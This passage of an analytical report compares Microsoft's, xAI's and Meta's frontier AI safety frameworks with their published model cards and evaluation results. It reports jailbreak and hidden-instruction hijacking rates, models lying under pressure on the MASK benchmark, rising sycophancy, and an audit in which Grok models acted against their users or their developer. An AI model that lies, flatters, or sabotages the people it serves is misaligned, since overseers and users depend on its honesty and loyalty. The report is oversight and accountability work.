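| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked capabilities | CBRN weapons, cyber operations, advanced autonomy | The same three, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation, both without thresholds |
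| Models that Microsoft screens | Models built for, or expected to have, frontier capabilities; any model with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs of pre-training | Models in scope of legal requirements for frontier models; models that Microsoft fine-tunes with more than a third of the base model's computing |
| Meaning of "frontier capabilities" | Defined in a footnote | Not defined |
| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After material changes to a deployed model's risk |
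| Publication | Summary of evaluation results and of the deeper assessment; public risk classification | The same, plus whatever regulation requires |

Microsoft's new version screens more large models, because the EU AI Act's usual cut-off for its most demanding rules is 10²⁵ FLOPs, a tenth of Microsoft's old figure. But Microsoft dropped the rule that it would screen any model its teams were "optimizing for frontier capabilities", so an ambitious model trained with less computing can now go unscreened. It also deleted the definition of frontier capabilities while keeping the phrase as the condition for the second stage. Readers of the 2025 version could use that definition to argue about whether a model met the condition. The change log includes the new scope but not the deleted definition.

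Microsoft retained both of its promises about publication. A model's documentation will include "a summary of evaluation results, the deeper capability assessment, and safety and security mitigations", and the company will publish the model's risk classification, while taking care with hazardous and commercially sensitive information. This is more specific than Amazon's promise to publish information about its safety evaluation. However, a model that goes no further than the screening has no deeper assessment to summarise and no classification to publish. Microsoft could still publish that model's screening scores, which "evaluation results" arguably covers, and state that the model was not assessed further.

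### MAI-1-preview and MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft introduced MAI-1-preview in August 2025. According to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Unveils First In-House MAI Models*, Microsoft trained it on roughly 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and it entered the LMArena text leaderboard, where users vote on competing answers, in about thirteenth place. A model at that rank was clearly not ahead of the frontier. It probably fell below the compute trigger too, since 15,000 H100s would have to run continuously for about half a year to reach 10²⁶ FLOPs. So if Microsoft screened MAI-1-preview, the procedure would almost certainly have ended at that step.

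On 2 June 2026, Microsoft AI presented MAI-Thinking-1 as a medium-sized reasoning model that matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks (*Introducing MAI-Thinking-1*, 2026). Customers could request early access.

Microsoft's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* contains almost nothing on safety. It gives no threshold or safety score, and six of its fields, including the acceptable use policy, read "The provider has not supplied this information". It refers readers to a technical paper for "extensive detail" on safety evaluations.

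Microsoft AI's paper *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives detail on other questions, but states that structured dangerous-capability and uplift evaluations "are out of scope for this release". Its chapters on safety evaluation and red-teaming do not name the framework or give the model a rating.

Microsoft AI did test whether MAI-Thinking-1 refuses harmful requests and whether attackers can get around the refusals. It compared the model with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on an internal benchmark with eight categories of harm, weighing safe answers to dangerous requests against needless refusals of ordinary ones. MAI-Thinking-1 did better in five categories, and CBRN was among those with the largest gains. Microsoft AI then ran about 9,500 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The table gives the share that succeeded.

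| Type of jailbreak | MAI-Thinking-1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simple disguise | 4.4% | 7.0% | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| Several disguises combined | 17.6% | 13.9% | 17.4% | 15.0% |
| Attacks that adapt to the model's answers | 26.8% | 32.3% | 25.1% | 26.4% |

MAI-Thinking-1 resists attacks about as well as its rivals, whose figures include their providers' filters. But more than a quarter of the adaptive attacks succeeded, and Microsoft AI reports no capability test measuring how much a successful attacker could gain.

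Human testers also worked through more than 2,170 scenarios in 25 policy categories, with five to ten conversational turns each. In the categories that Microsoft AI gave top priority, attack success fell by roughly 22% between the first measurement and the final model. These tests did not cover agentic tool use, although Microsoft advertises the model for agentic coding and its framework tracks autonomy. In a separate round, Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside vendors examined areas including cyber misuse, for which Microsoft AI gives no figures. They also found that the model answered requests it reliably refused in English when they were translated into Yoruba, Khmer and four other languages. Further training closed much of this gap.

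The paper gives enough detail to estimate whether the framework required a screening. Training takes about six FLOPs per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). With 34.7 billion active parameters and 33.55 trillion tokens, MAI-Thinking-1 took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, which is below the EU's cut-off. That figure excludes the later reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for good results on practice tasks. Reinforcement learning would have had to add some 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs for the model to reach the cut-off. That is possible, but the model was probably out of scope under the 2026 rules. It would have been a closer case under the 2025 rules, because Microsoft could hardly deny that it was aiming for a highly capable model.

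In August, Microsoft made the model more widely available. The updated announcement, Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026), still describes safety as a balance between harmful answers and needless refusals. It adds no rating and no reference to the framework.

### The coding and security models

MAI-Code-1-Flash, a smaller model for programmers, came out on the same day as MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card* (2026) lists three benchmarks, CyberBench, CyberSecEval and SecRepo, without scores. It does give scores for seven mathematics, science and visual coding benchmarks and four coding benchmarks. Microsoft ran the three unscored benchmarks mainly to see whether the model withstands attacks and writes secure code. Some CyberSecEval tests measure whether a model can help an attacker, but Microsoft doesn't specify which parts it used.

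Microsoft reported much more about MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, which it released on 27 July 2026. This is a version of the coding model with further training in finding and repairing security flaws. Only approved customers can use it, inside a Microsoft scanning system called MDASH. Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), its model card, gives these results for the model working alone:

| Benchmark | What it measures | Score |
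|---|---|---|
| CVEBench | Exploiting real flaws in web applications | 0.314 |
| CyberSecEval4, threat intelligence | Understanding reports on attackers | 0.553 |
| CyberSecEval4, malware analysis | Working out what malicious code does | 0.33 |
| CRSBench | Running a complete cyber reasoning system | 0.651 |
| ExploitGym | Writing working exploits for kernels, ordinary programs and browsers | 0 in all three |

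The model did far better inside MDASH, where it works alongside other models. Microsoft replaced 80% of the system's existing models with it, and the system's score on CyberGym, a collection of more than 1,500 tasks based on real software flaws, rose from 88.4% to 95.95%.

Microsoft's AI Red Team also tested malware generation, the discovery of flaws in critical infrastructure, end-to-end exploit development and long tasks with many steps. These are close to what the framework's cyber ratings describe, but the card contains no results for them. An unnamed outside assessor reported "no critical-severity findings". That doesn't rule out high-severity findings, and the phrase probably refers to the security industry's scale for individual flaws, not to the critical rating in Microsoft's framework.

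The model's likely rating is unclear. The framework's medium level covers partial automation of tasks such as choosing and planning attacks, "but not execution". If the CVEBench figure is a success rate, the model carried out about three in ten of the attacks it attempted, which goes beyond that description. To reach the high level, a model must meaningfully help a low-to-medium-skilled attacker cause serious disruption, and the zeros on ExploitGym suggest this model falls short of that. But Microsoft ran the benchmarks on the release version, with its safety training in place, so some of those zeros may be refusals. Amazon's hacking tests had the same weakness.

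The framework probably didn't require any of this testing. A model with 5 billion active parameters would need more than 300 trillion tokens of training to reach 10²⁵ FLOPs, roughly ten times what Microsoft used for its much larger model. The rule on fine-tuning applies only when fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute used to train the base model, which specialised training seldom does. So Microsoft published its best capability results for a model that its framework seems not to cover, and for the larger general model it either withheld such results or didn't run the tests. Microsoft more likely reported the results because of the product itself, since customers want to know how well a security model finds flaws, and anyone selling one has to explain why criminals won't get it.

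### Two explanations for the missing results

On the charitable reading, the screening procedure worked. *Microsoft strikes out on its own*, a news analysis of the launch, notes that MAI-Thinking-1 trailed rivals on graduate-level science and agentic coding in Microsoft's own tests. It scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, against 99.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and human raters preferred Opus in 52% of comparisons and MAI-Thinking-1 in 43%. It was therefore not a frontier model by the 2025 definition, so Microsoft owed no deeper assessment. Screening is meant to let a company focus its experts' time on the models most likely to be dangerous.

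The other reading is that the public can't tell from these documents whether Microsoft ran the procedure. AIME is too easy to belong to Microsoft's own screening set, which excludes benchmarks on which the best models typically score 70% or more. None of the MAI documents identifies the screening set or gives a date or result for the screening. "Out of scope" also sounds like a decision about what to include in the project, and a company could write it whether the model had passed a screening, never needed one or missed one by mistake.

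The scores and the computing estimate make the charitable reading likely for MAI-Thinking-1, but readers have to infer this, though one sentence in the model card would have settled the question. A framework does little for the transparency that paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments calls for if outsiders can't tell a cleared model from an unexamined one, even when the company follows the framework faithfully.

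### Larger models and stronger claims

On 17 November 2026 Microsoft announced a second generation of MAI models, including MAI Code 2 and the security model MAI Cyber 2 Flash. Microsoft claims that the security model beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a security benchmark at under 2% of the cost per task, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing*. Access to the security model is again limited. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said that preventing harmful actions by AI was his top priority, according to The Korea Times' *Microsoft unveils AI models for coding, cybersecurity as it takes on Anthropic* (2026).

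If Microsoft's claim is right, its screening could miss a small model that leads the field in hacking, because security isn't one of the six general abilities the framework uses to identify frontier capabilities. Microsoft says it intends to move the screening towards direct tests of the dangerous capabilities.

The company also offers to license its models' weights to customers who want to customise the models. Those customers could weaken the safety training, deliberately or not. The 2026 framework lists the ability to fine-tune a model as a reason to repeat the deeper assessment, but this applies only to models that have already had one.

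A larger general model will be a proper test of the framework. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reported in October that Microsoft had finished pre-training MAI-Base-2 in 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. The base model for MAI-Thinking-1 took about three weeks on half as many of the same chips, judging by the running times in its technical paper. If the chips were about as efficient the second time, MAI-Base-2 used more than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, twice the EU's cut-off. Microsoft would then have to screen it under the 2026 rules, and could no longer justify a card without results by saying the model was too small.

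### Reporting levels

| Model | Release | Reporting level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-1-preview | August 2025 | Not rated | News of the launch only |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 2 June 2026, preview | 0 | Refusal and jailbreak tests only |
| MAI-Code-1-Flash | 2 June 2026 | At most 1 | Names security benchmarks without scores |
| MAI-Cyber-1-Flash | 27 July 2026, restricted | 1 | Cyber results with no link to the framework |
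| MAI Code 2 and MAI Cyber 2 Flash | Announced 17 November 2026 | Not rated | News of the launch only |

MAI-Cyber-1-Flash comes close to level 2. Its card mentions "leading indicators of cyber capability", which echoes the framework's name for the screening stage. But the phrase in the card refers to direct tests of hacking skill, and the card never mentions the framework, its risk categories or its four ratings. The card also has no results for CBRN weapons or autonomy, so even a generous rating of level 2 would cover only one of the three capabilities for which Microsoft has thresholds.

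## xAI and the Grok models

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could not argue that its models trailed the leaders, as Microsoft plausibly could, because it wrote in its first model card that its models "push the frontier of AI capabilities". xAI also chose numerical thresholds, so anyone can compare a model card with the framework. Some 2026 documents call the company SpaceXAI, a name it now trades under.

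### Forty-two days without a card

xAI published its draft framework on 20 February 2025, the same week it launched Grok 3, and planned to release an updated version within three months. May passed without one. Grok 3 had no model card.

Grok 4 came out on 9 July 2025, again without a card. Eight days later, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, wrote that xAI had not answered Fortune's questions about whether a card existed or would appear. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards. Nolan points out that Google and OpenAI had also released models before their cards were ready. But those companies had usually published some safety information about their most powerful models, and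 xAI had published none about Grok 4.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied that the company had done no safety testing. He said it had run "dangerous capability evals" on Grok 4 but gave no results. If he was right, xAI had results in July and chose not to publish them with the model.

xAI finally published both documents on 20 August 2025, 42 days after Grok 4's release and three months after its own deadline for the framework.

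### The two numerical thresholds

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) covers two risks, malicious use and loss of control. For malicious use it names four benchmarks, all of which Amazon has also used: the Virology Capabilities Test, WMDP, BioLP-bench and Cybench. It sets no threshold on any of them. Its two numerical thresholds, which it calls "risk acceptance criteria" for deployment, apply to other tests:

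- Restricted queries: xAI built a set of harmless and restricted biology and chemistry questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Its system has to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones.
- Dishonesty: the model has to lie on fewer than 1 in 2 questions in MASK, a public honesty benchmark.

The first threshold concerns refusals, so a model able to explain in full how to grow pathogens could still pass if it refused to answer or its filters blocked the response. The Seoul commitments allow companies to define thresholds by safeguards in this way. But the result then depends on how hard users try to get around the safeguards, and xAI doesn't specify whether the 1 in 20 limit includes jailbreaks.

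xAI sets no threshold for hacking. It relies on outside assessments that its models remain less capable than a human professional at attacks that require many sequential steps. The February draft included example thresholds for capability benchmarks, and critics noticed that Grok 4's hacking scores were well above them. It was never clear whether those thresholds applied before or after safeguards, and the final version dropped them.

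The publication promise is also weak, and both Amazon and Microsoft promised more. xAI lists benchmark results among the things it "may publish" and mentions sharing them with "relevant audiences" when it releases a major model.

### What MASK measures

MASK contains 1,000 questions. For each, testers put the model in a situation where lying would help. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The testers then ask a neutral version of the question to find out what the model believes. They count a lie if the model holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it under pressure. The dishonesty rate is the number of lies divided by the number of questions.

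Evasive answers count as not lying, as do questions on which the model has no stable belief. Grok 2, an older model, lied on 63% of questions and answered only 14% honestly. A model could pass xAI's threshold with a lying rate of 49% while answering only a small minority of questions honestly.

Critics object to using MASK to assess loss of control because it measures whether a model will say false things when its instructions push it to, whereas the worry about loss of control is mainly that a model will pursue goals of its own. A model with hidden goals would have good reason to behave honestly in a test, and an honest model can still have the wrong goals. The model may see the zoo scenario as role-play or recognise it as a test. Critics also argue that 50% would be far too high even if MASK measured the right thing.

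xAI does not appear to have answered these critics directly, but its framework concedes part of the case. It describes loss-of-control scenarios as speculative, says that realistic tests are hard to build, and acknowledges that a model may behave differently when it recognises one. It treats deception as a tendency that might make such scenarios worse, and promises more thresholds later. This is a fair reason to measure lying, since people who supervise an AI system depend on what it tells them. But it doesn't justify using MASK as the only threshold for loss of control. A high score is a warning about the model's honesty under instruction, while a low score is very weak evidence that people could keep control of it.

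### Over the threshold within a week

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, was the first test of the framework. It reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new programming model, well over the threshold xAI had published six days earlier.

xAI released the model anyway and didn't acknowledge that it had exceeded the threshold. It argued that Grok Code Fast 1 was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous areas, and that few people would use a coding model as a general assistant, so the MASK result raised no serious concern. The framework makes no exception for weaker or specialised models. The second argument is also odd for this particular risk, because a coding agent runs commands on people's computers and then reports what it did.

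The card was also slightly late. xAI wrote in its launch announcement that it had "quietly released" the model a week earlier under the codename sonic and had deployed several new versions since. The company promised further improvements within days, so the card described a model that would soon change.

### What the models can do

The table shows the capability results from the next four cards, which cover Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast, Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20. Grok 4's scores on ProtocolQA, FigQA and CloningScenarios come from the Grok 4.1 card, which also gives most of the human baselines.

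| Benchmark | Grok 4 | Grok 4 Fast | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 60% | 54.5% | 61% | 54% | 22% |
| BioLP-bench | 47% | 39% | 37% | Not reported | 38% |
| WMDP-Bio | 87% | 85.2% | 87% | 91% | 61% |
| WMDP-Chem | 83% | 77.5% | 84% | 90% | 43% |
| ProtocolQA | 76% | Not reported | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| FigQA (reading figures in biology papers) | 29% | Not reported | 34% | 66% | 77% |
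| CloningScenarios (planning genetic cloning) | 45% | Not reported | 46% | 67% | 60% |
| WMDP-Cyber | 79% | 81.4% | 84% | 91% | None |
| Cybench, unaided | 43% | 30% | 39% | 53% | None |
| MakeMeSay (manipulating another AI model) | 12% | 12% | 0% | 8% | None |

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports worrying results plainly. xAI writes that Grok 4's biology capabilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines". The model scored 60% on the virology test through the programming interface and 71% in the web version, although xAI used only the questions without images. Amazon's Nova Premier had scored 30% on the same benchmark. On Cybench, Grok 4 solved 43% of challenges unaided, while Nova Premier solved 2.5%. xAI removed the model's safeguards before these tests, so its scores are a better guide to capability than Amazon's filtered hacking results.

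The card has other gaps. xAI ran no radiological or nuclear tests and argued that governments restrict the relevant information and materials. It based its reassurance about hacking on third-party testing but did not publish the results. Critics who compared versions of the card found that it had originally named the UK AI Security Institute as the tester. xAI removed the name within two days but kept the claim and left the card's date unchanged.

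xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) followed on 19 September, the day the model launched. It contains no human baselines and uses Grok 4 as its yardstick, concluding that the new model "remains below" Grok 4's dangerous capabilities. This holds for the biology and chemistry tests and Cybench, but Grok 4 Fast did slightly better on WMDP-Cyber. The comparison is also less comforting than it sounds, because a model can be weaker than Grok 4 and still far outscore virologists.

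On 17 November, again on launch day, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) added three biology benchmarks and a full column of human scores for biology and chemistry. This is the most informative of the four capability sections. The scores show that the model beats experts at answering factual questions and troubleshooting virology, matches them on other laboratory procedures, and does much worse at reading scientific figures. xAI warns that the human baselines probably understate what specialists can do in their own narrow fields.

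xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (7 April 2026) showed that the model had improved greatly at reading figures. The model also overtook the human baseline on CloningScenarios, 67% to 60%, but xAI still wrote that it performs worse than people on that test, in a sentence almost identical to one in the previous card. xAI no longer reported results for BioLP-bench, although its framework still named the test. Grok 4's virology score fell from 60% to 55%. xAI did not explain the change, which may have occurred because it now included the questions with images.

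xAI's reasoning about hacking also changed. Grok 4.20 solved 53% of the Cybench challenges, the highest share of the four. xAI argued that this did not exceed the current frontier and so did not substantially increase the risk. Microsoft's screening relies on the same kind of comparison and has the same weakness.

None of the four cards compares a capability score with a threshold, because the framework has no thresholds for capability scores.

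### What the models refuse, and when they lie

A second group of results describes how the models behave with their safeguards on. These results are not from capability tests, but both of xAI's thresholds apply to them.

| Measure (lower is better) | Grok 4 | Grok 4 Fast | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chat requests answered | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Malicious agent tasks carried out (AgentHarm) | 14% | 8% | 14% | 30% |
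| Successful hijackings by hidden instructions (AgentDojo) | 2% | 0% | 5% | 33% |
| MASK dishonesty rate | 43% | 47% | 49% | 27%, modified test |

The near-perfect chat results in the first two cards were partly due to a testing error. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI admits that it had evaluated only the English prompts, although it had described the test as covering six languages. In the corrected test, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of harmful requests with reasoning on and 5% with it off. xAI deserves credit for publishing the correction, but the error shows how little readers can infer from near-zero rates. One critic also reported that Grok 4 still complied with a direct request for a way to make sarin, a nerve agent, in the week after xAI published the model's card.

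These chat figures don't show whether xAI met its 1 in 20 threshold, because they come from a broader set of requests about crime and violence. The closest evidence is a separate test in the Grok 4.1 card of the filter that screens biology and chemistry questions. The filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions and none of the chemistry ones, which would be within the threshold. When users added instructions designed to fool the filter, known as jailbreaks, it missed 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry ones. The model might still have refused some of the questions the filter missed, so the system may have answered a smaller share than these rates. Whether Grok 4.1 met the threshold may therefore depend on whether jailbreaks count, which the framework doesn't specify.

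The MASK results are easier to check. Grok 4 had a dishonesty rate of 43%, which was under the threshold. Grok 4 Fast was also under it, at 47%, with reasoning on, but its rate rose to 63% with reasoning off, a setting available to users. xAI calls this increase interesting and doesn't mention the threshold. xAI found that adding an instruction to be truthful lowered the rate to 21% with reasoning and 54% without, so the model would still have exceeded the threshold with reasoning off. xAI advised developers who needed a truthful model to add such an instruction and keep reasoning on.

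xAI wrote in its framework that it "directly instructs its models to not deceive". The system prompt that xAI itself used for Grok 4 Fast a month later did not include this instruction. In the Grok 4 Fast model card, xAI describes the safeguard as in place, then reports further down the same page that it wasn't.

Grok 4.1 scored 49% with reasoning and 46% without. With 1,000 questions, random variation alone gives the 49% figure a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the test can't reliably show that the model was below 50%. xAI writes that honesty training reduced lying, but its table shows a higher rate for Grok 4.1 than for Grok 4. The rate of sycophancy, defined here as abandoning a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one, rose from 7% to 19%.

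xAI modified MASK for Grok 4.20 without explaining how, so the 27% can't be compared with the threshold. Its table still sets the new figure beside Grok 4's 43% from the original test. A better addition was an automated audit that put the model in detailed scenarios and looked for misuse and sabotage. Grok 4.20 acted against its user in 14% of the relevant scenarios and against xAI in 4%, compared with 23% and 12% for Grok 4. This is much closer to loss of control than a question about mammoths, though the scenarios included operators with highly unethical aims and xAI attached no threshold to the results.

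The same card contains the worst results in the table. Hidden instructions hijacked Grok 4.20 in a third of attempts, and the model carried out 30% of malicious agent tasks. xAI nevertheless concluded that safety training had greatly improved its robustness.

### How xAI rewrote its framework

xAI replaced the August framework twice within a year.

| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
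| Numerical thresholds | Under 1 in 20 restricted queries answered; under 1 in 2 MASK questions answered dishonestly | The same | None |
| Named benchmarks | Four for misuse; MASK and a sycophancy test for loss of control | The same | None |
| Risk areas | Malicious use, loss of control | The same | CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
| Reporting | Results that xAI "may publish" | The same | Results "will be documented" |

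xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, was mostly the August document under a new name, adapted to a new California law. It kept both thresholds, even though two models had by then exceeded one of them in at least one mode. It says that reviews before deployment look at benchmark results and at how well safeguards work. It also allows that the expected benefits of a release may outweigh the risk that a benchmark identifies, which gives xAI a way to release a model that fails.

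xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force from 30 June, is a different document. It takes its four risk areas from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI now promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and will release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin. Its possible methods include uplift studies, which none of the four cards reported.

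This describes xAI's internal process better, and few critics would miss the MASK threshold, but xAI didn't replace it with anything outsiders can check. The document refers to "risk tiers" and to deciding whether "a threshold has been reached", but defines neither the tiers nor the threshold. Under the Seoul commitments, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Outsiders could do that for Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025, but not for any model released under the 2026 version.

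### Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7

xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated 14 July and revised on 20 July, is the first under the new framework. It describes the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry as "solid but sub-threshold". This is the closest xAI has come to reporting a result against a threshold, but the card doesn't state the threshold or mention the framework.

The scores make the claim hard to interpret. Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on the virology test and 90.9% on WMDP-Bio. Both are higher than Grok 4's scores, and xAI had called biology the area of highest concern for that model. If 65.5% is below the threshold, then the threshold is at least about three times the expert average, or it depends on something other than this test.

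Grok 4.5 also did well on hacking tests. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, it scored 80.4% without safeguards, just behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6%. The original *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, published six days before the revision, left out Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and listed Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at zero because it refused the task. The revision lists Opus 4.8 at 78.1%. xAI also changed its description of the WMDP tests from run with safeguards to run without them but left the scores the same, so one of the two descriptions must be wrong.

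The dishonesty rate fell to 0.67%, apparently mainly because xAI changed the grading. xAI no longer counts answers in which the model is obviously playing a role, which accepts one of the critics' main objections. It also calls the result "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The sabotage audit and manipulation test from the Grok 4.20 card are missing, although the new framework lists loss of control and harmful manipulation as risk areas.

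The Grok 4.5 card describes the model as already available through the coding tool Cursor and several other services but gives no launch date, so it is unclear whether xAI published the card on release day. xAI also published a card for Grok 4.6, but it is unclear whether that card was ready on release day. *Introducing Grok 4.7*, Cursor's launch page, refers readers to an official card with capability and safeguard tests. That card probably came out with the model, unless Cursor added the reference later.

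### Routine reports, few visible consequences

Publishing model cards became normal at xAI. The company published none for Grok 3 but has published them for at least eight models since August 2025. It now states in *Trust & Safety* that it publishes detailed cards for each of its frontier models.

| Model | Card | Published by release day? | Reporting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | None | No | 0 |
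| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | No, 42 days late | 0 at launch, then 2 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | No, after a quiet release | At least 1 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | Yes | 2 |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | Yes | 2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | Unclear | 2 |
| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | Unclear | 2 |
| Grok 4.6 | Date unclear | Unclear | Not rated |
| Grok 4.7 | Date unclear | Probably | Not rated |

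xAI passes the repetition check, but none of the rated cards reaches level 3. A general statement that Grok 4 poses "a low risk" isn't a threshold finding, and neither is "sub-threshold" without a threshold. Amazon did the reverse at launch, giving conclusions without figures. For Grok 4, xAI could have reached level 3 by adding that 43% was below its threshold of 50%. For Grok Code Fast 1 the equivalent sentence would have been an admission that the model had failed.

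The results did affect safeguards. xAI attributes its filters for biological and chemical weapons questions to Grok 4's high scores in those subjects. It doesn't say when it switched them on, and it published the card six weeks after releasing the model. The cards for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 describe the filters as "initial mitigations" introduced in response to the latest results, which can't be literally true each time.

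The model cards contain no sign that a test result delayed, restricted or stopped a release. The clearest cases where one might have were Grok Code Fast 1 and the faster mode of Grok 4 Fast, which both exceeded a threshold xAI had set for itself. xAI responded to one result by explaining why it didn't matter, and to the other by advising developers on how to prompt the model.

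## Meta from Llama 4 to Muse Spark

Meta published two experiments with human participants before it had a framework. It then published almost nothing about severe risks for the first models it released under one. A year later it replaced the framework and published a safety report of more than 150 pages. Having a framework therefore can't by itself explain how much Meta reported.

### Two uplift studies and no framework

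Both experiments tested Llama 3, a family of open-weight models. Meta published the results in July 2024, two months after signing the Seoul commitments, in the paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

In the hacking study, 62 volunteers from Meta attempted a simulated attack with internet access but no AI model. Half had experience in offensive security and half were novices. They then attempted a different attack of similar difficulty with the internet and the largest Llama 3 model. Meta compared how many phases of each attack they completed and found no significant improvement in either group. Because everyone worked without the model first, practice should have made the model look more useful than it was. This makes the lack of a significant improvement more convincing, although a slightly harder second attack could still have hidden a real benefit.

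In the weapons study, pairs of participants had six hours to write a plan for a fictional chemical or biological attack, from acquiring the agent to delivering it. Some pairs had moderate relevant training and others had none. The control pairs used only the internet, while the others also had Llama 3, with web search, a library of hundreds of scientific papers and the ability to run code. Experts scored the plans for accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and chance of success. Meta again found no significant uplift, but it published neither the scores nor the number of pairs, so readers can't tell how large an effect the study might have missed.

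Llama 3 gets reporting level 1, the highest level a company without a framework can reach. But the Llama 3 studies were better evidence than that level suggests, because they measured how much the model helped people.

### Two frameworks built on outcomes

Meta (2025) cites the Seoul commitments in the opening lines of its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. The framework starts with the catastrophes Meta wants to prevent, such as an automated break-in at a large company that follows the best security practice. For each catastrophe, Meta writes a threat scenario that describes an essential part of the route to it. In the break-in scenario, a model takes over a fully patched network either very quickly or for far less than criminals charge for the service. Meta then lists the abilities the scenario requires, such as solving complex hacking challenges at a professional's level, and tests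 for them.

The risk thresholds depend on how much a model would help someone carry out a scenario. Meta changed them in April 2026, when it published a replacement framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| Moderate | No significant uplift towards a scenario. Meta can release the model. | No substantial contribution to any scenario. Meta can deploy the model. |
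| High | Significant uplift, but not enough to carry out a scenario. No release until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. Meta deploys only with validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate. |
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario and safeguards can't prevent it. Development stops. | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one despite safeguards. Development continues only if the risks are acceptable. |
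| Publication | Meta plans to keep sharing information through model cards and papers | A preparedness report for each frontier release |

The word "uniquely" made the 2025 critical threshold very hard to reach, because Meta's model didn't meet it if an attacker could have managed with some other tool. Meta also conceded that the science of testing was too weak to measure uplift numerically. It left the judgement to an internal process that senior managers sign off, so outsiders had nothing to check.

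AGORA's copy of this framework is dated February but is the July 2025 revision. Meta still calls it the first iteration in that text, so the thresholds were probably much the same when the company released Llama 4.

The most useful change in 2026 was to the baseline. Both frameworks count only catastrophes that people can't already bring about with existing tools, but the new one specifies tools "without access to general-purpose AI". This rules out the argument, made by xAI and Microsoft, that a dangerous ability is acceptable once existing models have it.

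Meta also made its corporate hacking scenario easier to meet by changing the target from a network with the best available security to one with typical security for its kind. But it replaced the instruction to stop development with "Develop with Mitigations", which gives the company more room to continue.

Meta now makes a much stronger promise to publish than before. A preparedness report must describe the risk assessment, the test results, the safeguards and the reasons for the launch decision in each risk area. Meta will also include expert human scores where they exist, and results for comparable models. It promises the report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which doesn't commit it to publishing by release day.

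### The Llama 4 card

Llama 4 came out in April 2025, two months after the first framework, and again anyone could download the weights. The model card for one version, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E*, has a section on critical risks. According to an excerpt archived by ConductAtlas, a site that compares company policies, Meta gave extra attention in its red-teaming to weapons materials (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive), child safety, and help with cyberattacks.

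For weapons, Meta wrote that it had used expert-designed tests of whether the model would meaningfully help an attacker. It didn't name the tests, give a score or state a conclusion. For hacking, it described using the framework's method of working out which abilities an attacker would need and building challenges to test for them. It concluded that Llama 4 didn't introduce risks that could plausibly enable a catastrophic cyber outcome. This is close to a threshold finding for one of the framework's two risk areas, but Meta again gave no results.

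The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) similarly found "minimal details" and no quantitative results in both areas in the card for Maverick, the larger Llama 4 model. It counted about one page on frontier risks in the Maverick card, compared with 36 in Anthropic's card for its Claude 4 models.

Llama 4 therefore stays at level 1. Meta clearly ran tests, and it had published more about Llama 3 when it had no framework. Both facts weaken the argument Meta could have made, that it didn't have to report more because Llama 4 wasn't a frontier model.

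### Muse Spark's chemical and biological tests

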